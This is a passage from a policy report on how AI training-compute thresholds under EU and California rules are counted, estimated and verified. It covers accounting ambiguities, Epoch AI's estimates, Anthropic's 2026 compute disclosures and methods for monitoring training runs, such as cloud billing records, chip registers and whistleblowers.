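California's method gives a total of 8.7 × 10^24. The EU's method also counts the compute for synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.11 × 10^25 and puts the model over the EU's threshold. If every amount of compute were ten times larger, the model would still be under California's threshold of 10^26, with a total of 8.7 × 10^25, but it would be over if California counted the way the EU does. In practice, then, the two thresholds are more than a factor of ten apart for a developer that uses synthetic data, and the gap is wider for one that relies on it heavily.

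Synthetic data can take far more compute than the table shows, because developers often generate much more text than they need and keep the best. If this developer kept one token in four, it would have to generate 12 trillion tokens to get its 3 trillion. That would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the whole pretraining run. The European wording seems to include the discarded text, since the developer generated it to improve the model. The RL formula's count of ten operations assumes that the model learns from everything it writes, so it also underestimates the compute when a developer throws away most of the attempts.

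Another ambiguity is whether to count arithmetic that the chips do twice. To save memory, engineers sometimes discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. This can raise the work from six operations per parameter per token to eight. Pretraining the example model would then take 9.6 × 10^24 operations instead of 7.2 × 10^24, although the finished model would be the same. Calculating 6ND leaves out the repeated work, while measuring the chips' activity may include it, along with the work lost in crashes. Unless the rule specifies which operations count, the total will depend on the method used.

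The widest definition would count the compute used in all the research behind a model. By Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI, this would make the total about ten times as large. No law counts this way, and doing so would be hard because one experiment may benefit several later models.

A cap on a whole company's compute would avoid the problem of dividing experiments among models, but somebody would still have to decide which work counts. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define this for a limit on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, but they prefer to exempt some work so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety and for giving outsiders access to their models. Because they expect companies to relabel work to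 escape the limit, they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which would help with training thresholds too. In the table, fine-tuning on example answers is less than a thousandth of the total, so regulators should not spend time on it.

### Estimating models that nobody has documented

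Few leading developers publish figures as complete as Meta's. To build its list, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from the companies it knew had enough hardware, then searched test leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. On the leaderboards, it looked for models that scored at least as well as the weaker models known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. This is a sensible way to find strong models, but it could miss a mediocre model that a lesser-known developer trained with 10^25 FLOP. SB 53's definition would cover such a model if its training used enough compute.

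If Epoch AI knows a model's parameters and training tokens, or the chips used and the length of the run, it calculates the training compute directly. Otherwise it often works backwards from test scores. For each test, it uses models with known compute to fit an S-shaped curve showing how scores rise with compute. It then uses each curve to estimate how much compute would normally produce the undocumented model's score, and takes the median of these estimates.

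To check this method, Epoch AI applied it to models whose compute it already knew, leaving each one out of the data used to fit the curves. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was 2.6 × 10^25 operations when Epoch AI left out only that model and 4.6 × 10^25 when it left out the whole Llama 3 family. Both estimates correctly put the model above the EU's threshold. But a regulator who relied on test scores would have wrongly put two other models above it. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, and the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. A smaller Llama 3 model took 6.3 × 10^24, and the method gave 2.0 × 10^25.

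This method is also likely to overestimate the compute used to train newer models, because better training methods let them match older models' performance with less compute. To reduce this error, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It gave no figure for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the result would probably be too high. It also didn't use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do better on tests partly by computing for longer before they answer.

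Remarks about cost are another source of compute estimates. In March 2025, Anthropic told an outside writer, quoted by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. From this, Epoch AI estimated between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 operations, with a central figure of 3.4 × 10^25. That range depends on what Anthropic paid for chips. At the prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume, $30 million buys between 5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so the model could fall on either side of the European threshold.

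Some estimates rest mostly on comparisons with other models. Epoch AI gives Claude Opus 4 a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26 operations, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, mainly because it is larger than earlier Claude models and may have been trained on a similar scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. It lists OpenAI's video generator Sora because users preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 operations, and because OpenAI has more compute than Meta. Inflection-2.5 is even closer to the threshold. Its developer said it took 40 percent of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 operations by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised this to exactly 10^25 because the model outperformed its predecessor, which reportedly took 10^25.

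Epoch AI grades its estimates and shows its reasoning, and its list is good enough for research on trends across hundreds of models. But a law has to classify each model individually, and a factor of 2.2 can change the classification of a model near the threshold.

### How many models are above the thresholds

In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI graded nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It named another 22 models that it thought were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP. The Grok-3 estimate was 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Epoch AI graded as high-precision.

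Developers have released many large models since then. Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimated how many would exceed the thresholds, both using Epoch AI's database of notable models. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the low and high figures below are the ends of a 90 percent interval, while in Epoch AI's they come from a conservative and an aggressive scenario.

| Forecast | Threshold (FLOP) | Date | Low | Middle | High |
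|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning start with all the compute available for AI and work down to individual models. The compute used to train notable models grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, while another analyst projected that total AI compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. They average the two rates, giving the slower one three times the weight, and get growth of about 4.1-fold a year. They then assume that 40 percent of this compute will go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in the two years after that, with the rest going to inference, experiments and other uses.

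Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest model in the database in 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models with at least a tenth of its compute accounted for 90 percent of that year's training compute, and models with between a hundredth and a tenth accounted for nearly all the rest. This pattern had been fairly stable since 2017, so they assumed it would continue. The simulation fills each tenfold band with randomly sized models until the band's compute runs out. In 2023, the top band contained about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, enough for six models averaging 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

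The result depends heavily on the size of the largest run, because the other bands are set relative to it. If the largest model takes half of the year's training compute, at most one other can be as large, but if it takes only 5 percent, up to 20 models can be that size. Past shares mostly fell between 10 and 50 percent, and Kumar and Manning extended the range down to 5 percent because low shares strongly affect the results. For 2025 to 2028, they also drew the share from a log-normal distribution instead of a uniform one, because they expected more companies to join the leaders.

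The forecast's assumption about training's share of compute looks shakier than it did in 2025. Denain and Wu's figure for OpenAI's final training runs is 9.6 percent of research and development compute. That is already far below 40 percent, and the share would be even lower if the total included inference for customers. If OpenAI is typical, there may be fewer large models than the forecast implies. This error would matter less if the share were wrong by the same factor every year, since the forecast is mostly about growth. The database creates an error in the other direction. It includes only models that meet tests such as high cost, wide use or record performance, so it misses many models well below the frontier, and 10^25 FLOP will be well below the frontier by 2028 if the largest runs keep growing.

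Epoch AI started instead with how much companies would invest in the largest training cluster. In its middle scenario, that cluster costs $200 billion by 2030 and the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come close to the largest. Both forecasts predict that the number of models above a fixed threshold will grow quickly. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share a database and both assume that the past distribution of model sizes is a guide to the future.

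Neither forecast counts the models that a law will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU's rules don't apply to a model available only in China, and that it is unclear whether a video generator counts as general-purpose AI. But their forecast also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, which may acquire duties of their own. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, by training DeepSeek-V3 further. Epoch AI counts training runs, so it treats the two as one model, though a regulator might count them separately.

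### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, published statements about the compute used to train the company's models. McCandlish wrote on X that people often overestimate it, and that most of the year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases considerably less. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified in a later post that this includes RL and other training after pretraining.

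According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, Kaplan wrote that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research. Kaplan's reason was that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger runs. Compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and RL. By contrast, in March 2025 Anthropic told the same outside writer that it expected future models to be "much bigger" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

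Anthropic did not publish a total for each model or identify the ones above 10^26. Its 2026 models include small ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5, so "most" of them could be below the threshold even if the flagships are above it. Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who estimates the size of undisclosed models, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with the strongest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. If so, California's definition covers the strongest models. But this is a guess, and according to Anthropic's statement, at least some frontier models fall below the threshold.

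The accounting method is also missing. McCandlish's clarification about RL settles only part of it. Anthropic did not say whether the totals include synthetic data, discarded attempts or repeated arithmetic, and in the invented example above, the first two of these moved the total by more than half. There is a similar question about models that share a starting point. If a company takes a finished base model, continues its pretraining and releases the result under a new name, SB 53's wording suggests that the new model's total should include the old run. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its figures do. (How much of a larger model's compute should count when a smaller one learns from its outputs is a harder question.)

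Nesov's revised estimate shows how an outsider can misjudge a model's training compute by a factor of four without making an arithmetic mistake. Nesov first guessed that the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 operations in an 8-bit format, on hardware equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. That would take about three months at 40 percent of the chips' peak 8-bit speed. After the disclosure, Nesov guessed that Anthropic had trained in a 16-bit format, in which each chip is half as fast, and had used the equivalent of only 25,000 chips. Each change halves the estimate, bringing it to about 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

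The parameter method gives nearly the same answers. Nesov had assumed that the model used 650 billion parameters for each token and trained on 120 tokens per parameter, and now suggests about 450 billion and 60:

- before: 6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP
- after: 6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Here the agreement between the methods is not evidence that either is right, because Nesov had to choose the figures for both the hardware and the model to fit what little was known about prices and chips. Nesov revised both sets after Anthropic published one sentence. For Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, Meta supplied independent figures for the hardware and the model.

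The disclosure also makes test scores a less reliable guide to training compute. Kaplan published the pretraining loss of past Claude models along with their scores on an Anthropic index that combines many tests. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index. The equal losses suggest that pretraining had barely changed, so most of the gain probably came from RL and other later training. If that training used little compute compared with pretraining, a curve linking scores to compute would have wrongly implied a large increase in compute for the newest model.

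Anthropic has some interest in reporting a low figure for its own compute, because a model below 10^26 falls outside the American definition of a frontier model. But 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for the threshold for large developers to drop to 10^25, which would probably bring many of these models back in, so the statement seems unlikely to be an attempt to escape regulation. Outsiders may soon be able to check such figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed independent evaluators, who would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams and would monitor measures such as how it allocates compute.

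### Errors in both directions

Anthropic's disclosure shows that outside estimates were too high. For a regulator, an overestimate does less harm than an underestimate. If California expected a safety report for a model with an estimated 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and a true total of 8 × 10^25, the developer could quickly settle the matter by showing its records. Overestimates do more harm when legislators use them to choose a threshold. Legislators may see several leading models listed above 10^26 and conclude that a threshold set there covers the frontier, when some of those models are actually below it.

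Underestimates are harder to discover because nobody asks about a model that seems to be below the threshold. An outsider who calculates 6ND from a published model size misses the compute used for RL, synthetic data and discarded training runs. These omissions matter more as developers move compute from pretraining to later stages. Epoch AI gave no figure for o1 or o3, and some of the 22 models it could not rule out in mid-2025 may well have been above the European threshold.

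Public lists also leave out models that a developer has not announced. Kaplan's charts include three internal Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model, which Anthropic was already using internally, scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released. SB 53 applies before release, but outsiders could not have tried to estimate these models' compute until the charts appeared.

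It is also unclear whether some models are above the European threshold of 10^25. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list had low-precision estimates of 2.2 × 10^25 or less, so with an error typical of the test-score method, any of them could actually be at or below the threshold. Anthropic's statement of "less than 10^26" doesn't settle the question, because it could mean 9 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^24. To find out, a regulator needs the developer's parameter and token counts, or the chip-hours from the cluster's owner.

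## Monitoring large training runs

A developer may report the wrong figure for its training compute or fail to report a training run. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all three relied on self-reported compute figures, with no independent technical way to check them or to find unreported runs.

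Proposals for monitoring large training runs range from reading cloud companies' billing records, which a government could start doing almost immediately, to using chips, which nobody has built, that keep a tamper-proof count of their own operations.

### Reported and unreported runs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into declared and undeclared computing. For computing that the developer has declared, inspectors have to confirm that it produced the model in the way the developer describes, and that the model has the properties the rule requires, such as a passing score on a safety test. For undeclared computing, they have to account for all use of the data centres they know about and make sure there are no large ones they don't know about. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland,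 2026) divides audits of AI companies in nearly the same way.

Baker and colleagues consider treaties between rival states, where a whole government may be hiding a training run. They describe six layers of checks. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power draw. The other three use people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to cover the entire problem by itself, so that the others still work if one fails. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably circumvent the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress. A national regulator dealing with a company has an easier job, because it can demand documents and punish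 people for lying.

These methods apply to large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of chips running for several months. Five thousand H100s running at 25 percent of peak speed for 90 days perform about 10^25 operations, which is the European threshold, so the methods suit rules set at that level or above. They are poorly suited to a ban at 10^24 operations, because 500 chips could finish a run of that size in the same time.

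Most of the readiness ratings below come from Ansari (April 2026). A "deployable" method has working systems or prototypes, a "near-term" method needs engineering but no basic research, and a method that "needs research" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Method | Could it reveal an unreported run? | Could it check a reported run? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company logs and audits | Only if the run is in the logs | Yes, in detail | Some disclosures exist; full logging is a proposal |
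| Cloud billing records | Yes, at that provider | Yes, through chip-hours | Deployable |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Partly, by showing who is behind a large order | Very little | Near-term |
| Register of chips | Indirectly, by showing that chips are missing | Confirms the hardware | Near-term |
| Satellite and power data | Finds large sites, not runs | Gives a rough upper limit | Deployable for coarse detection |
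| Location checks in chips | Shows that chips have moved | Confirms the site | Near-term in software |
| Operation counters in chips | Yes, on chips that have them | Yes, directly | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if someone talks | Yes, if someone talks | Ready, according to Baker and colleagues |
| Inspections | Only at known sites | Yes | Deployable |

### Records inside the company

The easiest evidence to get is what companies already record. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing broke down an $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Most of the money went on research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went on serving customers. Companies have good reason to be careful with such figures, since investors can sue over false ones. But the figures are in dollars, so they don't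 show how many large training runs the company did. At Denain and Wu's prices, half of that bill would pay for somewhere between 8 and 37 runs of 10^26 FLOP, or for none if the money went on small experiments.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute, one of three measurements meant to let outsiders follow the pace of AI development. The company said it chose compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

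*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes limiting the share of compute that companies spend on making AI more capable, and describes what verifying that limit might involve. A training threshold is a different kind of rule, but the log used to verify the limit would contain every training run, so it could help verify a threshold too.

Under the proposal, each job on the company's chips gets a row in a database. The row records the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), the type of chip, the time window and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it must also include the code and datasets, plus pointers to any other jobs or AI agents the job started. When a job runs a model for customers, the row records the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchanges are used for training.

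The company then converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, because a newer chip does more computation in an hour than an old one. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't, and the company estimates how much hardware sat idle. It publishes the percentages, perhaps every two weeks, together with its conversion ratios and an estimated error rate. It also describes about 30 of the projects it classed as not improving capabilities, drawn at random with probability proportional to their compute. An independent auditor checks all this, and the company publishes any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the disclosure in the company's SB 53 framework at first, which would let California fine a large developer for breaking its commitment, and later in financial reports, where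 the penalties are heavier.

In Dean and Larsen's made-up example, 64 percent of a company's compute goes to capabilities research, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to classifiers that detect misuse, and 4 percent to other research, while 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent serves customers whose exchanges the company later trains on. Dean and Larsen add this to the capabilities total to get 66 percent. Anthropic's filing shows roughly the same pattern, with most spending on research and under a third on customers. The two aren't directly comparable, because the filing reports spending rather than compute, and its research figure presumably includes safety work that Dean and Larsen would put in another category.

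Dean and Larsen argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to misreport. They think additional auditing could reduce the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. This figure is an estimate for a proposed design, and they wrote on their blog that they were not very confident in any given detail of the proposal.

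Whether a 6 percent error is acceptable depends on the rule. If the figure means a share of all the company's compute, 6 percent of Anthropic's half-year bill is about $530 million, enough for one to four runs of 10^26 FLOP. Larsen and Dean discuss a cap of 15 percent on capabilities work, and with that error a company reporting 15 percent might be using 21 percent. An auditor could therefore tell from the totals that a company had moved most of its compute away from capabilities research, but would have to look at the rows for individual runs to tell whether it had stayed below a training threshold.

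A threshold rule avoids the hardest part of the sorting. Westover and Sheffield, who tried to define capabilities work for this kind of limit, concede that the boundary is too fuzzy to classify activities by their real effect. Under a threshold, the auditor only needs to know which jobs went into a particular model, which is mostly a matter of record. Those jobs still have to be added up sensibly, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends a method that is practical, is hard to game and does not discourage companies from managing risk. Counting safety tests toward a model's total, for example, would give developers near a threshold a reason to run fewer of them.

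### What cloud companies can see

A company can leave a training run out of its own log. But some of the largest AI developers rent most of their chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The companies they rent from therefore also have records of what they used. Cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing, and they also record network layout, power draw and bandwidth, partly to catch fraud. An authority could check a developer's declared total against these records and ask about a large customer that has declared nothing.

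Identity checks would also show who is behind an account. Banks already have to identify their customers, and under similar rules a cloud provider would verify a customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose before renting out a large cluster. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which the provider also keeps a running total of each customer's chip-hours and sets warnings at fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. For a threshold of 10^25 operations, which takes about 11 million H100-hours to reach at 25 percent of peak speed, a provider might first question the customer at a quarter of that total, or 2.8 million H100-hours.

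Such a check is technically simple for any one provider, and Biden's executive order set a precedent by requiring identity checks on foreign customers. But no provider can see what a customer rents elsewhere or does in its own data centres. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly hopeful that providers could detect jobs that developers split to avoid a rule.

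A running total also goes up when a customer trains nothing at all. A popular chatbot could use 11 million chip-hours just answering questions.

### Telling training from inference

At least for pretraining, the pattern of work distinguishes training from inference, though the number of operations doesn't, because both consist mostly of multiplications. In pretraining, thousands of chips process parts of the same batch, pause to combine their adjustments to the model, and start on the next batch, repeating this for weeks. In inference, small groups of chips answer unrelated requests and exchange little with other groups, and the load varies with demand.

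A cloud provider can measure some signs of AI training from outside the customer's software. It can see power use and network bandwidth for the whole cluster, and processor core and memory activity for each machine. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on these signals, using data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs.

The 95 percent accuracy figure is for telling AI training from other computing activity in general, not from inference specifically. It also comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on jobs that their owners had disguised. Even 95 percent accuracy produces many false alarms when the target is rare. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs, ten of them are unreported training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time in both directions. It will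 flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 innocent jobs. That is accurate enough for deciding which customers to ask for an explanation, but far too inaccurate to justify cutting anyone off.

RL makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because the chips are doing inference while a model writes the answers it will learn from. Generating synthetic data is also inference, although the EU counts it toward training compute. A monitor that looks for the regular pattern of pretraining will miss more of the legally relevant compute as developers shift it to RL and synthetic data generation.

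An authority could restrict what the chips are able to do instead of guessing what they are doing. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes dividing a data centre into small pods and limiting the network traffic that can leave each one, which would leave enough for inference but not for frontier training. Training can require far more traffic than inference. If every pod holds a copy of a model with 100 billion parameters and shares its adjustments after each batch, at two bytes per parameter, each pod has to send 200 gigabytes per batch. For inference, a pod can send users just the text of their answers, at a few bytes per token.

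Lucid Computing's design would show either that frontier training was not happening or that it had become too expensive to be economical, but the second part of this guarantee applies only to models at least ten times the size of current frontier models. The design would do little to help enforce a rule whose threshold is at or below today's largest runs. Training methods that need less communication also weaken any limit on traffic, so how quickly those methods improve matters a great deal.

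### Registers of chips and clusters

A register would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its owner and location from factory to scrapyard, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample. Suppose a register lists a million chips and 10,000 are missing from their recorded locations, enough to complete a training run slightly above the European threshold in eight weeks. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 300 are in place is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent.

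Inspectors cannot learn from a missing chip where the others are or what anyone is doing with them, and one missing chip may be a clerical error. Older hardware is a bigger problem because a new register would have to establish retroactively where it is. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone, and they suggest it may be possible to locate many such chips retroactively.

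Ansari rates chip registers as a near-term measure. Biden's reporting rule for large clusters would have been a first step toward one, but it no longer exists, and the new state registers list developers, not hardware. Analysts can already search customs records for unusual trade routes through intermediary countries.

### Buildings and electricity

A hidden cluster still needs a building and a power supply. 100,000 H100s would draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, based on the 20,000-chip machine that Sastry and colleagues cite. The electricity company will know about a load that large, and infrared images can reveal the heat.

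Observation from a distance also works without the owner's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods by the access they require and calls those that need little or no access "national technical means".

Such observation can't identify the work inside the building. Climate simulations and financial models also run for a long time at high power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power data would wrongly suggest AI training. Such observation also misses small training runs. The language model BLOOM, Ansari's example of a distinctive power profile, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts and roughly a thousandth of what the 100,000-chip cluster draws. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers.

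Power data is more useful for narrowing down what could have happened at a known site. If a developer says it trained a model in a data centre that never drew more than 10 megawatts, that power draw limits how many chips could have been running at once.

### Checks built into the chips

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends it a random challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places narrow the area down. Relaying the message can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer.

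Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough to check where chips are, and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. Ansari also notes that the H100 already has security features that could sign its replies. Software versions are feasible in the near term, but strong protection against tampering needs research. A location check is particularly useful for export controls. For a training threshold, it confirms that the chips are in a data centre where somebody can monitor them, but doesn't show what work they do there.

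Counting operations on the chip itself would be much more informative. The H100 already has performance counters that track operations, memory access and traffic between chips. Ansari considers these the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat, because they were designed for finding faults and the chip's firmware can access them. They could still be useful for domestic regulation of cooperative companies. One purpose-built design would take up little space on the chip. It would scatter 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each across it, which together would equal at most about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

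Ansari cites an estimate that the counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to be in enough of the world's chips. If manufacturers had started in April 2026, the counters would be widespread sometime between late 2031 and early 2034.

Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious version in which the chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model. These certificates would settle most questions about a reported run, and if the chips could not skip issuing them, they would also reveal unreported runs. But security features for AI chips do not yet work across the many chips of a large cluster, and such features have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker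 and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Measuring from beside the chips

Devices attached to existing chips avoid some of these problems. Both sides can inspect the designs, and the makers can optimise for security because the devices don't also have to be fast.

A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between machines, and analysts compare it with the work the developer declared. Simpler taps capture only part of the traffic. The strongest version has to intercept all communication between chips, which means redesigning hardware that manufacturers keep secret or package with the chip.

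Inspectors can use power sensors to check whether the work the chips did matches the work the developer declared. Suppose the sensors show that 10,000 H100s were busy for 90 days, and the developer declares one training run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations. At 25 percent of peak speed, the chips would have performed 1.9 × 10^25 operations, which leaves 7 × 10^24 unexplained. But at 15 percent, the declared run alone would have taken the full 90 days. Denain and Wu consider both rates normal. Inspectors therefore have to know how efficiently this particular job should have run on this particular cluster, and Baker and colleagues list how to calculate that as an open research problem. They conclude that measuring from outside suits rules that can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared computing.

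Inspectors can check the declared run by repeating part of it. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals and records which data it used between them. Inspectors then choose a few intervals at random, redo the training on a cluster that both sides trust, and check whether they get roughly the same parameters. This method, called proof-of-learning, needs only a fraction of the original compute. It also needs further tests, because a developer might be able to fabricate records for training that never happened. Ansari rates the method as needing research.

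*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, gives a more optimistic timeline. It finds that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and that existing hardware would be enough for some agreements. This is compatible with Ansari's timetable if the early systems use inspectors and added devices rather than new chips.

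### Employees and inspectors

A large training run involves many people, any of whom might report it. Whistleblowers are the only source in the table that could reveal a run anywhere, including at a site unknown to regulators. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of what their employer has told the authority, so that they can recognise false statements, and having them meet inspectors regularly in person. Anonymous reporting and financial rewards would also help. California's SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require anyone to compare the company's declared compute with what they saw at work.

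Interviews can expose a hidden training run when employees' stories don't match. Intelligence agencies can look for evidence without anyone's permission, though they may be unable to share it. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of these methods uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. A lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that no such run took place.

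Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips, read the logs and check the seals on any monitoring devices. Ansari rates such inspections as deployable, with long precedent in nuclear arms control. They are too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring, and inspectors who visit during a quiet week may learn little about the previous three months unless the logs are trustworthy. The most demanding audits, which would include short-notice visits and continuous monitoring to catch active deception, are not yet feasible.

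METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives some idea of what outsiders can achieve with a developer's cooperation. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that might help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and how far its findings depended on the redacted material. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so access to it did not settle every question. A regulator checking a threshold would need simpler facts, and could require confidential access by law, as Illinois will for its auditors.

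### Few owners, large sites

Each of these methods becomes harder to carry out as the number of owners grows. Auditors can work inside five companies but not five thousand. Identity checks catch more when a handful of cloud providers rent out most of the large clusters, because customers have fewer alternatives. A chip register can start at the factory because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities made chips at the more advanced manufacturing scales. Location checks could spread quickly even if Nvidia were the only company to adopt them. Whistleblowing also works better in big organisations, because more people know about a run.

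Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta probably used less than half. Auditing all five would therefore leave most of the world's AI chips unexamined, and many of those chips could be used for training. The five may use a much larger share within a few years, in which case auditing them would cover more of the chips.

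Computing hardware is distributed very unevenly between countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one. The United States can therefore regulate a large part of the hardware without a treaty. It can't send inspectors to the rest, and China's hardware, at a ninth of the American total, is still enough for a great many training runs of 10^26 operations.

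According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold growth a year. This growth makes the largest sites harder to hide, but it also makes individual training runs harder to notice, because a site with a million H100s could finish a run of 10^26 operations in under five days, between other jobs. Satellite images and the electricity bill would look much the same that week as in any other, so an authority would have to learn of the run from the logs, from devices inside the data centre or from someone who works there.

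## Allowing for more efficient training

A compute threshold can go out of date even when developers count their compute honestly and inspectors see every large run, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. A threshold set between those two amounts of compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

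Anyone who sets a threshold therefore has to guess how quickly training will keep getting more efficient. According to Barnett, published estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. At the low end, a threshold remains mostly meaningful for a year or two, but at the high end it is out of date before a yearly review.

### Where the savings come from

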